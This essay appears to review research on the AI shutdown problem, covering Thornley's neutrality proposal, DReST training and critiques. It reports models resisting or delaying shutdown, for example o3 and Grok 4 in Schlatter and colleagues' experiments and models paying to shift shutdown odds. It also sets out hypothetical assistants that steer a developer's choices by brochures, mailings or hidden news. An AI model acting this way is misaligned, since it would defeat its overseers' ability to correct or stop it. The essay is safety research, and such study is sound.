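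But comparing case by case can also lead the assistant to make this kind of trade. Suppose that a donor will improve either the clinic, to (11, 3), or the school, to (3, 11), with equal chances, and that the developer is still equally likely to pick either project. The expected scores are (10.5, 2.5) if she picks the clinic and (2.5, 10.5) if she picks the school. Before the donor's announcement, the assistant can set up an automatic mailing that will persuade her to pick whichever project the donor improves. With the mailing, the scores are (11, 3) if she picks the clinic and (3, 11) if she picks the school. Each decision is as likely as before, and the result is better in both cases, so a neutral assistant will set up the mailing if doing so lowers each score by less than half a point. The developer might like the results, but the mailing would determine her choice.

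Soares and colleagues called this managing the news. In Thornley's version, an agent about to observe a coin toss can first build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the toss shows that a longer run would be profitable. The robot doesn't change the agent's earnings if shutdown comes early, but it raises expected earnings from $2.50 to about $3.33 if shutdown comes late. Under Neutrality+, if a dollar counts the same whether shutdown comes early or late, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot.

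Thornley's main reply is that the agent would have to commit itself in advance to steer the decision. If the donor has already improved the clinic, persuading the developer to choose it costs money and does not improve the outcome of either decision, so a neutral assistant does not try to persuade her. Developers can try to make such commitments expensive. A neutral agent also won't spend money to hide its actions, even from people who would shut it down if they noticed, so it will choose a cheap, obvious robot over a more expensive secret one. Thornley adds that if a secret commitment were the cheapest, the agent would probably commit to shutting itself down immediately unless the news was the very best. That would be fairly safe but would make the agent almost useless.

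### Decisions other than shutdown

Developers can make an agent neutral about shutdown more easily than about most things. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so a developer can record exactly when it happens and reward the agent accordingly. To make the assistant neutral about the grant, its developer would have to decide what counts as a case, and both obvious definitions have problems.

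If she defines the cases by what she decides, the assistant might still send the money to the clinic after she has picked the school, because it cannot rank (10, 2) and (2, 10). It would need separate training to carry out her decision. If she instead defines the cases by where the money ends up, the assistant would avoid diverting the money, because it would take effort to shift from one case to the other. But if funding the school took some paperwork and funding the clinic took none, the assistant would not do the paperwork, even after she had picked the school.

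Neutrality also prevents some forms of help. Suppose the standards are rival hypotheses and the assistant has found out that the health standard is right, but the developer is about to choose at random. Telling her would raise the expected score from 6 to 10. But a neutral assistant compares outcomes case by case, and the clinic is worth 10 and the school 2 whether or not it tells her. It therefore treats a warning the same way as the brochure, and stays silent if sending the message has any downside. The developer could train the assistant to value honest reporting for its own sake, whatever she decides, but neutrality would not produce this behaviour.

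Stuart Armstrong and co-authors studied a related form of steering in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), in which an agent learns its goal while already acting on it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent can influence what it should expect to learn. The agent may then push the process towards a goal that is easier to achieve. Suppose the assistant judges the result by health if the developer picks the clinic and by education if she picks the school, and that the donor has improved the clinic. The clinic then scores 11 and the school 10, for an average of 10.5 at even odds. Buying a brochure that makes the clinic 90 per cent likely lowers the score by 0.3 points whichever project she picks, but raises the average to 10.6, so this assistant buys it, whereas a neutral assistant would not.

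Armstrong and co-authors instead propose a process in which the agent learns facts about its environment that its own actions cannot change. This suits cases where the standards are rival hypotheses, because no brochure can change which one is right. If both standards are right, her decision is not evidence of such a fact. The designers would have to establish what she would have decided if the assistant had not interfered, which may be hard.

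### An agent that has been asked to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes once it hears the order, and an AI agent's preference might also change when people ask it to shut down.

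Thorstad adds a stage to the model in which a human can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request is evidence that carrying on may have terrible results, so shutdown could be the better option even for an agent that doesn't mind tampering in itself. An agent that respects people's wishes would also mind tampering after such a request, which violates the theorem's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself.

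This depends on the agent caring about what people want, and Thornley argues that it may be hard to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad accepts this, but says that his dog does not always do what he wants either, and it will not eat him. He thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do what we want is likewise very different from one that causes a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it not to.

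He also discusses experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user also told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent. In follow-up work at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. These results support Thorstad's view that a clear request matters, although shutdown would only have kept the models from finishing a set of maths problems.

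His argument applies less well to steering, which can happen before anyone has made a request. An agent that would obey an order to stop, but would rather carry on, has a reason to prevent the order from being given, for instance by hiding bad news. An agent that respected people's wishes would not do this, but respecting wishes requires more than obeying requests. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since we may want an agent that is about to do serious harm to encourage people to stop it. A neutral agent would not give up anything to encourage them.

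### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues propose a design that does not need incomplete preferences. Their agent first compares actions by whether they comply with the human's current instruction to shut down or keep running. It compares how well two actions serve its task only if they tie on compliance, so the instruction has lexical priority over the task.

They explain why a large bonus for compliance could not replace comparing compliance and task performance separately. The bonus has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by disobeying, and those gains add up over many tasks, so no fixed bonus is large enough for all of them. An infinite bonus would make every compliant action infinitely good, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one. Separate comparison avoids both problems. The resulting preferences can be complete,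 but they violate continuity, like the preferences of an assistant that puts health first and uses education only to break ties.

Strict priorities cause problems when the agent is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because any journey could cause a fatal accident. They think an instruction to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty, provided the surroundings can handle the shutdown, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

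Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such an agent. It might not learn the priority from examples of human preferences. If the examples omit what the human had asked for, the agent will learn a fixed preference for running or for shutting down, whichever is more common in them. They suggest that an AI system should give the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) priority over users' requests. But they report that in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

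Even if lexical priority works as intended, it makes the agent obey the developer but does not stop it from steering her decision. The model takes the instruction as given and has no time dimension, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might pay now to be able to manipulate the button later. If the assistant puts obeying the developer above both standards, it will fund the school if she tells it to. But it can obey her equally well with or without the brochure, so whether to buy it depends on the two standards, and maximality again permits the assistant to buy it. If the assistant compared its options case by case after checking for obedience, it would carry out her decision and would not pay to shift its odds, though it could still set up the mailing before the donor's announcement.

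## Experiments on agents trained to lack a preference about shutdown

The case for training agents to have no preference about shutdown depends partly on how agents behave without such training. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, some leading models usually resisted shutdown unless told to allow it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs even when the instructions told it to allow shutdown even if this interrupted the task.

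Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* followed up these experiments by examining Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, and traced its resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. This counts against the idea that the model valued survival for its own sake. Thornley's worry remains, though, because an agent that cares only about its task also has a reason to keep running.

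*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a newer evaluation, covers many more situations. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents working on software and let the models check whether each request came from an authorised operator. It counted asking to postpone the shutdown as non-compliance. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models did not comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on a set of programming problems, 1.4 per cent of those using recorded sessions with developers and 3.6 per cent of those on command-line tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

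These low rates depend on the check. Without it, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23 per cent instead of zero. Some of this non-compliance may be sensible caution. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. Caution does not explain all of it, because in the sessions with developers about 61 per cent of the non-compliant answers came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

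An agent could obey every shutdown request and still try to stop people from making one. Thornley's proposal is meant to prevent this too, and two groups of researchers have tested whether training can produce the preferences it requires.

### A reward that falls with repetition

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train an agent by giving it the same task many times. Each time, the agent can choose between a shorter and a longer run. The more often it has chosen a length, the smaller its reward for choosing that length again. The agent cannot tell which run it is in or remember what it chose before, so it cannot alternate between the lengths. Its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then do the task as well as that length allows.

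This reward function is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The reward for a run is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m),

where i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of lengths available. The agent's score is c, the best possible score for a run of that length is m, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

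Suppose the grant assistant is practising by writing an assessment of the clinic and the school. Its best assessment scores 5 if it chooses an early shutdown and 10 if it chooses a late one. Dividing by m makes both worth 1, so the higher score gives the assistant no reason to prefer the late shutdown. Suppose also that λ is 0.9 and the assistant chose a late shutdown in its first run. In the second run, its best assessment earns about 0.95 if it chooses late again and about 1.05 if it switches to early. The expected rewards over four runs are as follows.

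| How the assistant chooses | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Late every time | 3.70 |
| By tossing a fair coin each time | 4.01 |
| Late and early in turn | 4.11 |

Taking turns would earn the most, but the assistant would have to remember its last choice. Without memory, it does best by tossing the coin. It also earns more by writing well, since a late assessment that scores 8 earns only 80 per cent of what one that scores 10 does. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that, over any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward chooses every length with equal probability and gets the best possible score at each.

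They use two measures to see how close an agent comes to this. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ_l P(l) · log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, NEUTRALITY is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice, 1 if it chooses each half the time, and 0.72 if it chooses one of them 80 per cent of the time. USEFULNESS is the average of c/m, the share of the best possible score that the agent achieves at the length it has chosen. An assistant that tosses a fair coin and scores 5 in early runs and 8 in late ones has a USEFULNESS of 0.9.

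### Simple agents in gridworlds

The agents in the first experiments moved around a gridworld, a small board of squares, and collected coins. In the main example, a run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The most valuable coin it could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins collected.

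The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button, and their average NEUTRALITY was 0.20. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and averaged 0.99. Their USEFULNESS was slightly lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.94, but they learned to collect coins about as quickly.

In realistic tasks, a developer may not know m, the best possible score for each length. To see how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. NEUTRALITY was above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough. But a NEUTRALITY of 0.5 is a weak standard, since an agent can reach it while choosing the same length 89 per cent of the time.

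The experiments do not quite show that any one agent had incomplete preferences. In one gridworld, DReST agents always chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, and chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another gridworld, agents chose at random between that short run and the worse long run. An agent that did all of this would pass the small-improvement test for incomplete preferences, because it would still choose at random after the long run was improved. But Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each gridworld, so no single agent faced all three comparisons.

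In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect extends to gridworlds the agents had not seen. They trained neural networks on 976 boards, many of them rotated, reflected or shifted copies, and tested them on 200 others. With two standard training algorithms, DReST agents had NEUTRALITY scores of 0.75 and 0.77 on the new boards, while ordinary agents scored zero. The DReST agents also had higher USEFULNESS on these boards (0.74, against 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents), although the ordinary agents did better on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stops an agent from fitting its training boards too closely.

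### Language models that choose when to stop

Cullen and colleagues also trained four language models on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a task, such as analysing a dataset for an economist, and gave the score out of 10 that the work would get. The model had to choose when shutdown would come and, in most prompts, whether to deliver a stronger or a weaker piece of work. A model that satisfies POST would choose at random between the stronger piece at the early time and the stronger piece at the late time. They trained five copies of each model with DReST and five with an ordinary reward for the score, using a different random seed for each copy.

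The figures below come from Cullen and colleagues' October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. After finding that the order of the options accounted for part of their earlier language-model results, they reran the tests with larger models, randomised the order and had the models reason before answering. The results changed substantially. The August version had reported a NEUTRALITY of almost exactly 1 for both models it covered, and average probabilities of paying to influence shutdown of 30 and 23 per cent.

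In the rerun, the DReST models had a NEUTRALITY of between 0.65 and 0.88 on 500 prompts about new kinds of task, while the ordinary models scored 0.06 at most. Cullen and colleagues estimated these figures from eight answers to each prompt. With so few answers, even a fair coin would average only about 0.90, so the 0.88 scored by gpt-oss-20b was close to the result for a fair coin. USEFULNESS was at least 0.99 for every DReST model. The DReST models had therefore learned to choose at random between shutdown times while still picking the stronger piece of work, and they did both on new tasks.

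A harder test is whether the agents would try to change the odds of shutdown. In another 500 prompts, the time of shutdown was uncertain, and the agent could take an action that made a late shutdown more likely but somewhat harmed its work. One prompt asked for a summary of a legal case, and the action was writing a script to manage the agent's running time.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
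|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take the action | 65 per cent | 3 | 9 | 5.10 |
| Take the action | 25 per cent | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its expected score takes the action, but an agent that satisfies Neutrality declines it because the action lowers the score by two points whenever shutdown occurs. None of the training prompts involved probabilities, so a model could pass this test only by extending what it had learned to a new kind of choice.

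Cullen and colleagues also wrote 300 prompts in which the action raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The next table gives the percentage of answers that took the action.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
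| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate at which models gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points in the main test and by 17 to 27 points when the gain was small. But the DReST models still did this in 66 to 93 per cent of their answers in the main test. An agent that satisfied Neutrality would never do it, however much it stood to gain. The DReST models did it less often when the gain was small, which suggests that they were still weighing expected scores and had become only somewhat reluctant to give something up.

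The prompts presented the action as one of the model's options, gave no sign that anyone objected to it, and said that the work would be scored, so the high rates do not measure disobedience. Taking the action would, on average, produce better work. But Neutrality is supposed to override that motive, since the paperclip agent resists shutdown for the same reason.

Other prompts tested whether the models had learned a cruder rule, such as never changing the probability of shutdown. The DReST models took the action 95 to 100 per cent of the time when it improved the work at one or both shutdown times and worsened it at neither. They took it in only 3 to 8 per cent of answers when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each time. They accepted a lower score to make an early shutdown more likely in at most 2.4 per cent of answers, so the training had not made them seek shutdown.

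### What a random choice reveals

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. On this definition, NEUTRALITY directly measures whether an agent lacks a preference between shutdown times. But an agent can choose at random for other reasons, as the experiments on people showed, and it can lack a preference without choosing at random.

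Answers to the other prompts count against the simplest alternative explanation, which is that DReST made the models more erratic in general. Suppose that the DReST copies of Qwen3-14B had tossed a coin in 52 per cent of cases and otherwise answered like the ordinary copies. The share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown would then have fallen from 87 to about 68 per cent, as it did. But when the action improved the work with no drawback, the copies would have accepted it only about 74 per cent of the time, and they actually accepted it 97.5 per cent of the time.

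If noise affected only close decisions, it could not push a rate below 50 per cent. Qwen3-14B's rate in the small-gain test fell well below that, to 44.6 per cent. The result for Granite is less clear, because its average was only 1.7 points from 50 per cent and its five copies varied by much more than that. The other two models stayed above 70 per cent, so this argument does not apply to them.

The order of the options can also make a fixed habit look like random choice. If a model always picks the option listed first, shuffling the options will make it choose each shutdown time in about half of the trials. Its pooled answers would then score close to 1 on NEUTRALITY, although every choice was predictable. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes cases in which a small model favoured staying in operation with the answers in one order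 and stopping with them in the other. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared 20 models, found that order affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models.

Cullen and colleagues therefore compared answers given in a single order with answers split between two orders. NEUTRALITY was at most 0.06 lower with the single order, so almost all of the randomness remained when the order was fixed. This is good evidence that the rerun removed the problem from this measure.

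The definition can also mislead in the other direction, because language models are bad at choosing at random. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, and told them to select each with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict their choice. An attacker would succeed 75 per cent of the time if the models followed this instruction, but an attacker who had learned their actual habits would succeed between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time. It would be odd to conclude that the models preferred some servers to others, since they identified equal probabilities as the best strategy but failed to follow it.

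Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues still found strong biases at higher temperatures. Cullen and colleagues found that raising it to 1.6 changed the rates at which the untrained Qwen3-14B influenced shutdown by no more than about two percentage points. At a temperature of 2.0, 37 per cent of its answers were unreadable. DReST therefore produced a randomness that is hard to get from a language model by other means. However, because no temperature made the untrained model as random as the copies trained with DReST, the comparison cannot separate the effect of DReST from that of equally random choice.

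Even the right kind of random choice is only a step towards safety. The argument from POST to Neutrality also requires that an agent will not give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes it does not rank. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates this condition to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it.

The language models mostly behaved like the person with the coin. When shutdown times were certain, gpt-oss-20b chose between them almost like a fair coin, but when they were uncertain, the model paid to change the odds in 75 per cent of its answers. Granite chose least randomly of the four models, as measured by NEUTRALITY, and also paid least often, although four models are too few to establish a pattern. DReST may have taught the models to vary their answers in one kind of prompt without much changing how they value an early or a late shutdown.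 More capable models might also notice the inconsistency and stop paying. Cullen and colleagues see the fall in payment rates as support for the prediction that training for POST makes Neutrality more likely, and the direction of the change is consistent with that prediction.

This gap affects how useful POST would be as a failsafe. Thornley and colleagues intend POST as a second line of defence in case an agent learns bad goals. They think it may be easier to instil than good goals because it is simpler to reward and to learn. The language models still chose lengths at random on new tasks, but their tendency to decline to pay extended only weakly to choices involving probabilities.

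### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly when it would be better to keep running. In one of his examples, a gridworld run lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer run lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a DReST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers.

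The assistant practising its assessments has the same problem. It would score 10 if it always chose the late shutdown, but it averages 7.5 by tossing a coin. If the late assessment were worth 100, the assistant would average 52.5, just over half of what it could achieve. Its USEFULNESS would be 1 in both cases, because that measure compares each assessment only with the best one possible at the same shutdown time.

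Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that USEFULNESS differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected score would measure better. They do not use the expected score because an agent would have to always choose the longer run to maximise it, and would then have the preference that POST rules out. Thornley answers that a deployed agent will not face a choice between definite lengths, so it can work towards its goals as if the odds of shutdown were fixed. Cullen and colleagues leave testing this answer experimentally to future work.

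Even if the answer is right, a neutral agent loses 0.4 points of expected score by declining the action in the legal-summary prompt. If the late summary were worth 90 points without the action, instead of 9, and 88 with it, the loss would be 32.8 points. A developer who knew this could schedule a later shutdown herself without giving up any control. The loss is harder to avoid when only the agent knows what a longer run would achieve, because the agent will not go to any trouble to get one.

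Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax, and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown and how much harm they would do. The results from Biyani and colleagues give him some support, since most of their models nearly always complied with requests they could verify. But those tests did not measure whether the models would act to prevent a request, which DReST is also meant to make less likely.

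### Leaving other choices to a developer

No developer in these experiments makes a choice that an agent has left to her. The closest is a test in the August version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which predates the correction. In that test, a small model could influence a human overseer to obtain a longer run, and DReST lowered the rate at which it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. The overseer's only decision was about shutdown.

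A test with the grant would need to let the assistant hand over the decision and also influence it afterwards, such as through the brochure. If DReST used the clinic and the school in place of the two shutdown times, it would lower the reward each time the assistant funded the same project. This would teach the assistant to pick a project at random, so it would still be making the decision itself. To train it to hand over the choice, the developer would instead have to reward it for asking her, and then check that it carried out her answer whichever project she chose.
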